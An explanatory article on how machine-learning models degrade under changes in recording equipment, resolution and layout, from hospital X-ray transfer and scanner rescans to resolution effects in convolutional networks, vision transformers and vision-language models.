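# How machine-learning models cope with changes in input format, resolution and layout

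## The same content, recorded differently

Machine-learning models take in images, pages and text as arrays of numbers. The same object can produce very different arrays depending on what equipment recorded it and how it was arranged. A model trained on one kind of recording often does worse on another, even when a person would see no important difference. The problem occurs in document scanning, software that operates computer screens, the wording of prompts for language models, and hospitals when a department replaces a machine.

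At a Stanford panel on 29 April 2021, Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain and an adjunct professor at Stanford, described how X-ray algorithms can fail at a new hospital. According to Stempniak, in *Artificial intelligence may not upend radiology until 2030s*, Ng's group had trained algorithms at Stanford's hospital that matched physicians at spotting several conditions on X-rays. The same algorithm would perform poorly at another hospital, where a technician might set up the imaging a little differently. Ng said a radiologist could "walk down the street" to that hospital and "do just fine". In a longer version, which Formtek's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes from an interview by Tekla Perry in IEEE Spectrum, the other hospital and its machine are both older. In Stanford HAI's *Health Care’s AI Future* (2021), Ng includes "my recent ones" among the models that degrade.

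That is two claims, one about models and one about radiologists, and none of these accounts gives a figure for either. The older hospital also probably differs from Stanford in more than its X-ray machine, since its patients may be older or sicker. If a model does worse there, the machine is only one possible cause.

### What changes and what stays fixed

A model learns from training data, and its developers hold back other examples, the test data, to see how it does on new cases. Both usually come from the same collection. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) warns that a good test score is then weak evidence of how the model will do at a new site. It adds that images arriving after a model goes into use have no confirmed diagnosis, so there may be no way to measure how far performance has dropped.

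For an input x with right answer y, p(x) describes how often each input turns up, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

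An input shift here is a change in how someone records or arranges content that leaves the content and the right answer the same. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the right answer for a given content, stays fixed.

However, x stands for a recording of a thing rather than the thing itself, a distinction Amos Storkey draws in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Call the thing x₀ and the recording x = f(x₀), where f is the measuring process. A change of equipment changes f, so the right answer for a recorded number may change even though the right answer for the thing, p(y|x₀), does not. Suppose a model that predicts whether parcels fit in a van was trained only on lengths in metres. A parcel recorded as 2 is too long. If the depot switches to inches, a parcel recorded as 2 fits easily, so the correct answer for "2" has changed although the parcels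 and the van have not. The correct answer is therefore fixed only for the content, and the model receives only the recording.

Castro and colleagues use the same idea to classify shifts in medical images, where the unseen thing is the patient's anatomy. Acquisition shift is a change in how anatomy turns into an image, caused by a different scanner or protocol. Population shift is a change in the patients themselves, such as their ages. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, in cases where the disease causes what the image shows. These shifts often occur together. In their example, researchers train a tumour-outlining model on scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of older patients, and hospitals then use it with 1.5-tesla machines on people of other ages. Image quality, brain size and the mix of tumours all differ from those in the training scans.

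Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* describes a real case of population change. A palliative-care model trained on the local community in Rochester, Minnesota, did not work well in Mayo's wider health system, because patients at a referral hospital differ in how ill they are. The paper also describes a format change that broke another algorithm, when a vendor's minor software release changed how results were laid out.

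Simple arithmetic shows how a change in disease frequency affects the reliability of a model's alarms, even when the scanner and model stay the same. A model that catches 90% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones will, among 1,000 people of whom 100 are ill, flag 90 ill and 90 healthy people, so half of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill and 99 healthy people, and about 8% of its alarms are right. A doctor who still relied on the 50% figure would be badly misled.

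The causes matter because they need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that lightly adjusting a model's outputs can often deal with a change in disease frequency, but only if nothing else has changed. Methods that work against changes of scanner fail when the disease has become rarer or more common.

Some changes of equipment fall outside the definition because they change the recorded answer as well as the input. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) cites the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care, where a more sensitive test moves patients from one disease stage to another although their health has not changed.

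### One form, three changes

Changes in resolution, layout and recording device are three common kinds of input shift, and a paper form can illustrate all of them. Suppose a clerk scans a letter-size invoice, 8.5 by 11 inches, at 200 dots per inch. The model receives a grid of 1,700 columns and 2,200 rows, about 3.7 million numbers, each from 0 for black to 255 for white. The box with the total starts 6 inches across and 9 inches down, at column 1,200 and row 1,800.

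Now the clerk sets the scanner to 100 dots per inch. This halves the resolution, the number of pixels for a given piece of the page, in each direction. The grid shrinks to 850 by 1,100, and the box starts at column 600, row 900. The apparent size of a quarter-inch-tall digit, the number of pixels it spans, falls from 50 to 25.

Layout is where the parts lie, relative to the frame and to each other. If the company redesigns the invoice and prints the total one inch from the top, the grid keeps its old size but the box starts at row 200. Layout can also change by accident. If the sheet lies half an inch too far to the right on the scanner glass, every mark moves 100 columns, and some positions that used to hold ink now hold blank paper.

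Finally, the office buys another scanner and uses the old settings. Every mark keeps its position and size, but the new scanner records white paper as 240 instead of 255 and ink as 45 instead of 20, and its software sharpens edges. Nearly every number in the grid is therefore a little different. Traces like these, which a device or its software leaves in every image, make up its device signature.

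An invoice's total stays the same when its file format, resolution or layout changes. In practice, buying a new scanner can change all of these at once. *RadEdit* (2023), which stress-tests medical image models with edited images, lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things that vary with the scanner and the protocol.

What the model does with the grid is compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input internally and that one can treat as a point in space. Two recordings of the same invoice should ideally land on nearly the same point, because the model works out its answer from there. The gap between them is measurable. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.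 It is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they turn apart. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people reuse for many tasks.)

### Lost information and changed conventions

A model may score lower on the new recordings because they contain less information, so a lower score alone does not show that the model failed to transfer what it had learned.

Suppose a program shrinks an image by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. A block with black in the top left and bottom right corners and white in the other two averages to mid-grey, and so does a block with the colours swapped. The two blocks show opposite diagonal strokes, but no method can tell from the average which one was there. At 10 dots per inch, the invoice's digits are two or three pixels tall and a 3 and an 8 become the same smudge, so neither a model nor a person can tell them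 apart.

Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels enlarges an image without losing information, since keeping one pixel from each block restores the original. Shifting the page 100 columns also loses nothing if no ink falls off the edge. Storkey's example is gamma, the curve a camera uses to turn light into pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a camera that takes the square root of brightness records 0.25 as 0.5, and squaring the result undoes this, apart from a little rounding. A reader who knew which of these conventions had changed would answer as well as before, so any accuracy the model loses is a failure to transfer. When a change removes information, even a perfect reader does worse, so the drop in the model's score can reflect both the missing information and a failure to transfer.

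Most real changes of resolution fall somewhere in between. The 100-dot invoice has permanently lost fine detail, but its digits are still easy to read, which is what matters for this task. One way to check whether degraded copies still contain the needed information is to have people read them. Another is to train a new model on them. If it does well, the information is still there.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests a lung-nodule detector on 21 chest CT cases in their original form, with simulated radiation dose cuts of 25% and 50%, and with slices 3 mm thick. A lower dose makes the image noisier. A thick slice averages over more depth, so a small nodule fades into the tissue around it. A hospital that scans this way would find it useful to know how many nodules the detector misses. But some of those nodules may have become invisible to anyone, so the test leaves open whether the detector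 missed something that was still visible in the image.

Ng's claim also needs the comparison with radiologists because an older machine can record an image under different conventions and also lose detail. If radiologists do read its images as well as those from the newer machine, the images still contain what the diagnosis needs, and the model's errors come from the model rather than from lost detail. If radiologists also do worse on the older machine's images, the comparison seems to be much weaker evidence against the model.

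### Ten scored cases

"Gets worse" can mean several things. Most diagnostic models give each case a score between 0 and 1, and someone picks a decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Suppose a model scores ten X-rays, four of which show disease, and switching to a new X-ray machine raises every score by exactly 0.2.

| Case | Disease? | Old score | Positive at 0.5? | New score | Positive at 0.5? |
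|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.05 | no | 0.25 | no |
| B | no | 0.10 | no | 0.30 | no |
| C | no | 0.20 | no | 0.40 | no |
| D | no | 0.25 | no | 0.45 | no |
| E | no | 0.35 | no | 0.55 | yes |
| F | yes | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | yes |
| G | no | 0.45 | no | 0.65 | yes |
| H | yes | 0.55 | yes | 0.75 | yes |
| I | yes | 0.65 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| J | yes | 0.75 | yes | 0.95 | yes |

The usual summary of such a model is its AUC (area under the curve), which Google's *ROC and AUC* explains as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four diseased and six healthy cases make 24 pairs, and the diseased case has the higher score in every pair except F against G, so the AUC is 23/24, or about 0.96. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC on the new machine is also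 23/24.

The model's decisions do change, however. On the old machine it labels three cases positive, all correctly, and misses F. On the new one it labels six positive, now including F but also false alarms on E and G. In a screening programme, the recall rate, the share of people the clinic calls back for more tests, would have doubled.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs, is also worse. The old scores average 0.375, close to the 40% of cases that are diseased, while the new ones average 0.575. An average that far off is a bad sign, though ten cases are far too few to judge calibration properly.

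In this example, a threshold of 0.7 easily restores every old decision, but somebody has to notice the change and know its size. A real change of device also may not shift all scores equally, and if it raises the scores of healthy cases more than those of diseased ones, the AUC will fall too. Still, similar shifts occur in practice. Thiringer and colleagues found that AUC stayed largely steady across slide scanners while the predicted probabilities changed, and breast-screening software has had similar trouble with its thresholds.

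### Rescanning the same object

The obvious way to test whether a model does worse because of the machine rather than the patients is to compare hospitals. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested pneumonia-detection models on 158,000 chest X-rays from three institutions. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on X-rays from outside their own hospital network. This fits the first half of what Ng said, but both the patients and the machines were different, and the result alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. The models could also tell with high accuracy which hospital system an image came from, so they may have used that as a clue to the diagnosis.

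A paired rescan separates the effect of the recording device from the effects of population and disease frequency. Researchers record the same set of physical objects on two or more devices, so only the device differs.

Scanning the same people at several sites helps separate the effects of equipment from differences between participants. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, used brain scans of 805 people from nine sites in Japan to measure how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. About a third of the 35,778 connections differed significantly between sites, but the cause was unclear because each site had its own scanner and participants. The team therefore scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites, in 411 sessions. Differences between sites within these nine men had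 to come from the measurement. By analysing both datasets in one regression, the team could estimate separately how much the equipment and the choice of participants contributed. Each contribution was at least as large as the differences due to psychiatric disorders, which the scans were meant to study.

*Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization* reports that measurements of size and shape differed significantly for 40 of 82 brain regions when the same people were scanned on four MRI scanners.

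People change a little between appointments, and Yamashita and colleagues had to treat variation from scan to scan as noise. Glass slides are more stable. Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 slides of breast tumour, one per patient, on five scanners, which gave 1,920 images. They also rescaled all the images to the same number of pixels per micrometre, so that differences in resolution would not be mistaken for something subtler. Two of the five scanners were the same model from the same manufacturer, which provides a control. As expected, those two agreed best; if they had disagreed as much as the rest, the measurements would have been at fault.

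Rescans capture less variation than comparisons between hospitals. Scans of nine healthy young men cannot show how a disease looks on each scanner, and slides from a single Stockholm hospital cannot show how preparation and staining differ elsewhere. Simulation, as in *Beyond Benchmarks*, makes pairs from existing scans, so nothing has to be rescanned. But it covers only the changes that somebody thought to simulate, and an old scanner may alter images in other ways.

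## Resolution: what changes inside a network when the number of pixels changes

Resizing is probably the easiest input shift to study, since it needs no second scanner. Enlarged copies are especially useful because they lose no information, so any drop in accuracy on them means the network has failed to transfer what it learned to the new size. Several kinds of network fail this way, sometimes badly, for reasons that depend on their design.

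### Apparent size in convolutional networks

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which slide small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and record how well each filter matches at each position. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones. If a dog moves 30 pixels to the right, the responses move with it. If the dog doubles in size, as when someone zooms in on a web page, the same filters no longer match in the same way. The network has to learn from examples that the large dog and the small dog are both dogs.

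Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, found that the usual way of preparing images makes the same object appear at different sizes in training and testing, even though the network receives the same number of pixels both times. During training, the software crops a random region of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes the examples more varied. During testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels on the shorter side and keeps the central 224 by 224.

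The difference is easy to work out for a square photograph H pixels wide that contains an object r pixels wide. In training, the random region is σH wide, where σ lies between 0.28 and 1. Resizing it to K_train pixels multiplies every length by K_train/(σH). In testing, resizing the whole photograph to K_test_image pixels multiplies every length by K_test_image/H. So

r_train = r × K_train/(σH)

r_test = r × K_test_image/H

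and therefore

r_test/r_train = σ × K_test_image/K_train.

The size of the original photograph cancels out. If a dog is 200 pixels wide in a 500-pixel photograph and σ is 0.6, the dog is 149 pixels wide in training and 102 in testing, a ratio of 0.69.

The recipe draws the region's area, σ², uniformly from its range, so σ averages (2/3) × (1 − 0.28³)/(1 − 0.28²), or about 0.71. Multiplying this by 256/224 gives an average ratio of 0.81, close to the figure of about 0.80 that Touvron and colleagues give. Objects are therefore about a fifth smaller in testing than in training, on average.

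If that mismatch matters, larger test images should give better results, with the best size near 224/0.80, or 280 pixels. The team tested this on ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network trained at 224 pixels. The test photographs came from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories.

| Test size (pixels) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 65.4 |
| 224 | 77.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 |
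| 384 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 |

The best result came at 288 pixels, close to the prediction. As a check, the team trained another ResNet-50 at 224 pixels without the random resizing, and larger test images helped it much less. That network also performed worse when the image size changed a lot, scoring 71.7% at 384 pixels. Random resizing therefore causes the mismatch in apparent size, but it also makes the network more tolerant of different sizes.

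### Averages over fewer positions

A second problem arises near the end of the network. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Average pooling replaces each grid with the mean of its 49 numbers, and the classifier uses these 2,048 means. For a 64-pixel image, the grids are only 2 by 2, so each mean comes from four numbers.

The layer has already replaced negative numbers with zero, so a mean is zero only if every number in its grid is zero. Suppose each number had a three-in-four chance of being zero, independently of the others. All four numbers in a grid at 64 pixels would be zero 32% of the time, but all 49 at 224 pixels would be zero less than once in a million times. Neighbouring numbers are not in fact independent, so the real difference is smaller. Touvron and colleagues found that the share of means equal to zero rose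 from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64. The share above 2 also rose, from 1.2% to 11.9%, because a mean of four numbers varies more than a mean of 49. At 448 pixels the grids are 14 by 14, and the means vary less than in training. At both 64 and 448 pixels, the classifier receives numbers outside the range on which it learned its weights.

To fix this, the team retrained the classifier and the normalisation step just before pooling on images at the new size. This raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7% at 64 pixels and from 76.6% to 78.4% at 448 pixels. Another fix took less compute: it stretched all the pooled values by one formula until their overall distribution matched the old one. Accuracy at 64 pixels stayed at 29.4%, so matching the overall distribution was evidently not enough.

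Some of the fall at 64 pixels may be due to lost detail, but a ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained at 64 pixels scored 63.2% on images of that size. The network trained at 224 pixels lost 47.6 points, so at most 13.8 of those were due to missing detail and at least 33.8 to a failure to transfer. Retraining the last layers recovered only 12.3 points, which suggests that most of the trouble lies in earlier layers, presumably in filters that learned to match larger objects.

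In the reverse experiment, which was even more lopsided, the network trained at 64 pixels scored just 13.0% on 448-pixel images, although they contain far more detail.

### Patches and position encodings

Most newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and treat each patch as one token. With 16 × 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, and an 896 × 896-pixel image gives 56 × 56 = 3,136. Many also add a class token, which collects information from the patches for the final answer.

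Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the model scores every token in the image, including the token itself. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. The token then takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens.

This calculation does not depend on where the patches lie, so the model also needs position encodings. The original vision transformers learn a list of numbers for each position and add it to the token there. A model trained at 224 pixels has 196 such lists, and an 896-pixel image needs 3,136. The usual solution is to interpolate, enlarging the 14 by 14 table to 56 by 56 as if it were a small picture. The new entries are blends of old ones, and two neighbouring patches now have much more similar encodings than any neighbours did in training.

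Rotary encodings rotate pairs of numbers inside each token's attention vectors by an angle proportional to the token's row or column. If the angle is 0.1 radians per column, tokens in columns 3 and 5 turn by 0.3 and 0.5, and the attention score between them depends on the difference, 0.2. This rule needs no table of positions, so it works for an image of any size. However, two patches in a 56-column image can be 55 columns apart, compared with at most 13 in training, so the angle differences can be larger than any the model was trained on unless someone rescales the angles.

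Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, tested eleven public vision transformers with up to 16 times as many patches as in training. The accuracy of DeiT-S, a small model from 2021, fell from 79.9% at 224 pixels to 41.2% on ImageNet photographs resized to 896. It was 31.3% when Bruce instead enlarged the 224-pixel test images, which adds tokens but no detail. The 48.6-point drop from the original 79.9% was therefore entirely a failure to transfer to the larger number of tokens.

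The three models with rotary encodings did no better. One of them, RoPE ViT-S, fell from 81.2% to 24.3% on the enlarged images. Stretching a learned table therefore can't be the only cause.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *ViT-5*. Their model combines rotary and learned encodings, and after training at 224 pixels it shows no noticeable drop in accuracy up to 512, while DeiT-III, an older model with only learned encodings, gets rapidly worse. But a 512-pixel image has only 1,024 patches, about a third of the number in Bruce's hardest test. Rotary encodings also may not explain the whole result, since ViT-5 changes several other parts of the network, and Bruce's RoPE ViT-S had already fallen to 77.7% on photographs resized to 448 pixels.

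*CLIMP* (2026) likewise reports that all of its models trained at 224 pixels became worse at matching images with captions when the images were two to four times that size. These included a rotary model and two models designed for variable resolutions, FlexViT and NaFlex. The model whose performance fell least uses Mamba instead of attention to combine tokens.

Wang and colleagues kept the learned encodings, arguing that a model with only rotary encodings could not tell an image from a copy with its patches flipped. This seems too strong, since an attention score with rotary encodings generally depends on the direction between two patches as well as the distance. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found that a single attention layer with rotary encodings could learn to output each token's coordinates.

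They also tried to predict patch coordinates from the embeddings of full-size models, using a simple linear formula on microscope images with no natural up or down. The score, where 1 is perfect prediction, was 0.86 for DINOv2, which has learned encodings, and 0.97 for DINOv3, which has rotary ones. Most models trained on labelled images scored far lower. Pawlowsky and colleagues then replaced the encodings with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches as the distance between them grows. This made position almost impossible to predict. But when they enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the altered DINOv2's embeddings followed local colour and texture more than the dog's head or body.

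### Attention spread over more tokens

Bruce's proposed explanation for the losses at high resolution starts from the fact that attention weights must add up to 1, so adding irrelevant tokens reduces the weight on a relevant one. Suppose one token among 196 scores 6 and the others all score 0. Its weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 195), or 403/598, which is 67%. If one token still scores 6 in a larger image, and the other 3,135 score 0, its weight is 403/3,538, or 11%.

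The remedy is to multiply every score by the ratio of the logarithms of the two token counts, here ln 3,136/ln 196 = 1.53. The score of 6 becomes 9.15 and the zeros stay zero, which raises the top token's weight to about 75%, slightly above the original 67%. Bruce shows that the exact multiplier depends on how far the top token's score exceeds the others, and in this example 1.46 would restore 67%. The logarithmic rule is exact when the top token holds half the weight in training.

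All of this assumes that the number of relevant tokens stays fixed as the image grows, but in an enlarged photograph it usually grows too. An eye that filled one patch at 224 pixels covers 16 patches at 896. If all 16 score 6 and the other 3,120 score 0, the eye's total weight is 6,455/9,575, or 67% again, so there is no dilution to correct.

Bruce makes the same point more generally, that replacing every token with the same number of exact copies does not change the output of attention. Real models have a few tokens that enlargement doesn't copy, such as the class token, so copying the patches can still do some harm. To measure this harm, Bruce repeated each patch token 16 times inside the model. DeiT-S lost 6.1 points, compared with 48.0 points from enlarging the actual images.

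Most of the damage must therefore come from something that changes in an enlarged image but not in a set of copied tokens. One candidate is the content of the patches. Each patch now covers a sixteenth of its former area at four times the magnification, so a patch that once held an eye may hold only a piece of eyelid. This would be the same apparent-size problem that convolutional networks have. The position encodings also change, and Bruce's experiments do not separate their effect from that of the patch content.

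Attention spread out much as the theory predicts in all six models where Bruce measured it directly, but Bruce notes that this alone doesn't show harm. The accuracy that models partly recovered with rescaled scores is better evidence for the remedy. Rescaling raised DeiT-S's accuracy from 41.2% to 60.0% on resized photographs and from 31.3% to 53.2% on enlarged images. All eleven models improved on the resized photographs and ten on the enlarged images. The median model recovered 33% of its lost accuracy on the photographs and 23% on the enlarged images, and none fully regained its accuracy at the training size.

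It is still unclear why rescaling helps. In small models that Bruce had trained for earlier work, rescaling moved the class token's attention even further from the pattern the model had learned. One public model, AugReg2 ViT-B, gained nothing from rescaling on enlarged images but gained 19.6 points from a different correction, which restores the share of attention going to the uncopied tokens. That correction made three of the seven models tested slightly worse. Several faults are probably involved, in different proportions in different models.

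Moderately enlarging images does little harm and can improve accuracy. When photographs were resized to give about twice as many patches as in training, seven of the eleven models were more accurate than at their training size, without any correction. Bruce attributes this to the known benefit of testing on images somewhat larger than those used in training, the same effect that made ResNet-50 most accurate at 288 pixels.

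### Whole images or tiles

Models that answer questions about images usually join a vision transformer to a language model. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) describes three ways these models handle images of different sizes. Early models such as LLaVA 1.5 resize every image to one fixed size, which discards detail. Tiled models cut a large image into pieces, process each piece separately and add a shrunken copy of the whole image. Native-resolution models process each image at its original size, so the number of tokens varies with the size of the image.

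A page of 1,344 by 896 pixels divides into six tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. If patches are 14 pixels wide, each tile contains 1,024 patches and the overview adds another 1,024, for a total of 7,168. A native-resolution model processes 96 × 64 = 6,144 patches for the same page. Tiling keeps the number and positions of patches in each tile and the overview the same as in training, so it avoids some of the problems above. But the edge of a tile may cut through a word or a table row. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites tiling's loss of overall structure and redundant computation as reasons for choosing native resolution.

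In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which approach copes better with changes in resolution. They collected 1,200 questions about high-quality images and shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. Eight models, all now old, answered every question at every size. The best known are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

All eight did worse on the smallest images, but how much worse depended heavily on the task. According to the straight lines that Li and colleagues fitted to the results, going from 112 to 1,344 pixels raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points for reading text but only about 2 points for judging the general content of a scene.

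To measure stability, they add up the absolute changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes and call the total the absolute continuous error, or ACE. A lower ACE is supposed to mean a more robust model. They conclude that native-resolution models reach higher peak accuracy than tiled ones but are less robust.

ACE penalizes a model for doing better when images contain more detail, as a good model should. If accuracy rises at every step, the changes add up to the last accuracy minus the first. MiniCPM-o-2.6 rose steadily from 0.363 to 0.585, so its ACE is the difference, 0.222. A model that ignored the image and guessed would have a better ACE, near zero.

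When accuracy sometimes falls as the image grows, ACE equals the accuracy at the largest size minus the accuracy at the smallest, plus twice the sum of the falls. Subtracting the overall rise from ACE therefore leaves twice the sum of the falls, which is a better measure of erratic behaviour.

| Model | Input | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | ACE | ACE minus overall rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
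| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.062 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| InternVL-2.5 | tiled | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.017 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | tiled | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed | 0.333 | 0.404 | 0.109 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.423 | 0.567 | 0.157 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | proprietary | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.026 |

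The difference between native and tiled models mostly disappears. Qwen2.5-VL is still the most erratic, but Kimi-VL, also native, is steadier than the tiled LLaVA-OneVision. The remaining differences may be partly noise. If one answer in ten flipped at random between two sizes, accuracy on 1,200 questions would typically change by almost a percentage point, and most of the drops in accuracy are no bigger than that.

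Comparisons within a single model are more informative, since Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision differ in much more than their input method. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) used the same vision transformer and maximum image size for both methods, and found native resolution more robust to images of unusual sizes and shapes. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) replaced tiling with native resolution and got comparable or better results on several tests. Its tiling software had sometimes rescaled small images by large factors, so the developers also tried resizing the native input to match, but a gap remained on one English text-reading test.

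Very small images may be an exception. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) shrank its test images in steps and found that Llama 3.2 Vision, which it classes as a fixed-size model, declined more gradually than the native-resolution Qwen2.5-VL. The paper suggests that enlarging a small image to the fixed size preserves some of its main structure. A native-resolution model may turn a 64-pixel image into only a few tokens.

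### Padding, sharpening and retraining

Li and colleagues also tried to find out whether small images are hard because they lack detail or because they produce too few tokens. They surrounded small images with blank space, which adds tokens without adding detail. Padding 448-pixel images to 896 pixels raised accuracy from 0.532 to 0.553, but padding them to 1,344 pixels lowered it to 0.525. For 224-pixel images, the largest gain was 0.008. These effects are small and could partly be noise.

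Padding also meets the assumption behind attention dilution, because it adds blank tokens without adding relevant ones. Li and colleagues suggest that too much padding draws attention away from the picture, which would fit the slight fall, of about a percentage point, at the largest sizes.

Next they used super-resolution, in which a second model enlarges the image and fills in plausible detail. Enlarging from 224 to 448 pixels raised accuracy from 0.445 to 0.473, compared with 0.532 for real 448-pixel images. The enlarged image contains no new evidence about the scene, so the gain must come either from making the existing evidence easier to use or from what the second model learned about typical images. Most of the gap to the real images remained, as one would expect if much of the needed detail was gone.

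Retraining on mixed resolutions gave an ambiguous result. Li and colleagues retrained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial reasoning questions with images of many sizes. Its average accuracy rose from 0.486 to 0.508, but its ACE hardly changed, from 0.224 to 0.220. They also report that ACE divided by average accuracy fell from 0.461 to 0.433, but most of that fall is due to the higher accuracy. The largest gain, from 0.454 to 0.607, was in the category closest to the training questions, so the model may mainly have become better at spatial reasoning.

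*RP-OPSD* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models can learn to use small images better. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on reduced images with guidance from a teacher model that received the originals. At half resolution, Qwen's average score on five tests rose from 71.45 to 77.54, with the largest gains on tests that involve searching for small details. The test images were the same before and after training, so the model had apparently been missing evidence that was still in them.

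### One pixel more or less

A good test of stability should change an image's size without noticeably changing its content. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) resized images by a single pixel. This usually affects almost nothing, but at certain sizes it changes the number of tiles or the grid of tokens the software uses. Touvron and colleagues had seen something similar in ResNet-50, whose accuracy dropped just after each multiple of 32 pixels, where the final grid changes size.

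The team compared one-pixel changes that crossed such a boundary with nearby one-pixel changes that didn't. Across seven models and four sets of questions, answers switched between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the change crossed a boundary. Both approaches had the problem. The average increase ranged from 3.8 to 5.3 points for the three native-resolution models and from 4.1 to 10.5 points for the four tiled models, though the 10.5 figure is based on few images.

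Crossing a boundary changes the pixels slightly as well as the arrangement of tokens. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues forced four of the models to process the same image under both arrangements, and the images from either side of the boundary under the same arrangement. The share of answers that flipped was 3.6 to 7.9 points higher when the arrangement changed than when the image changed.

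In one case, an extra pixel of height changed MiniCPM-V-4.5's input from four tiles to two and its answer from 24 to 1. When the researchers directed it to the text below the name "LOPEZ", using the same two tiles, it correctly transcribed 24. The model could still read out the needed information in 59.3% of 300 errors that the researchers had traced to a change of arrangement.

So in most of these cases the detail had reached the model, which failed to use it when answering the question. Further tests on one model, LLaVA-NeXT, support this by showing that it relied less on the relevant part of the image under the arrangement that had given a wrong answer. Blocking access to that part changed the answer only 39% of the time under that arrangement, compared with 82% under the one that had given a correct answer. Both figures subtract the effect of blocking an equal number of other tokens.

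Asking the models to check their answers fixed 18.5% of the errors where the information was readable. Progressively more help, including human annotations that pointed to the right field or selected the useful excerpts, raised the figure to 97.2%. This shows that the information was usable, but it isn't a practical fix because an ordinary user wouldn't have those annotations.

### Small text in current models

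In the most widely used models, much of the loss of detail happens before the model receives the image. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested seven models from late 2026 and worked out what each company's service does to large images. Claude's service shrinks them to at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side and a fixed number of tokens, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 drone photograph reaches the model about 6 pixels wide. Gemini's service caps the number of tokens. OpenAI's default setting keeps the full size but rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches, such as a 7,680 by 4,320 photograph.

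Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes at ten sizes on plain grey backgrounds and looked for the letter height at which each model read half of the codes. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that height was 4.2 pixels on a background 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels.

For Claude, image shrinking explains most of this. On the two largest backgrounds, the current setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels in each direction as an older one. If shrinking were the only cause, letters would have to be 1.74 times taller under the older setting. The measured ratios on the largest background were 1.73 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5, but on the next largest they were only about 1.55. The model can't recover letters that the service has blurred away, so the effect is mostly due to lost information and is weak evidence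 of how well Claude transfers between resolutions.

The result for the open model Qwen3.8-27B is more puzzling. Its service left the three smaller backgrounds at full size, yet the letter height it needed rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the background grew from 1,024 to 4,096 pixels wide. The letters lost no detail, but the empty grey area around them grew 16-fold. Diluted attention is a plausible cause because, as with padding, the number of irrelevant tokens grows while the number of relevant ones doesn't, but Vohra and Xu did not test for it.

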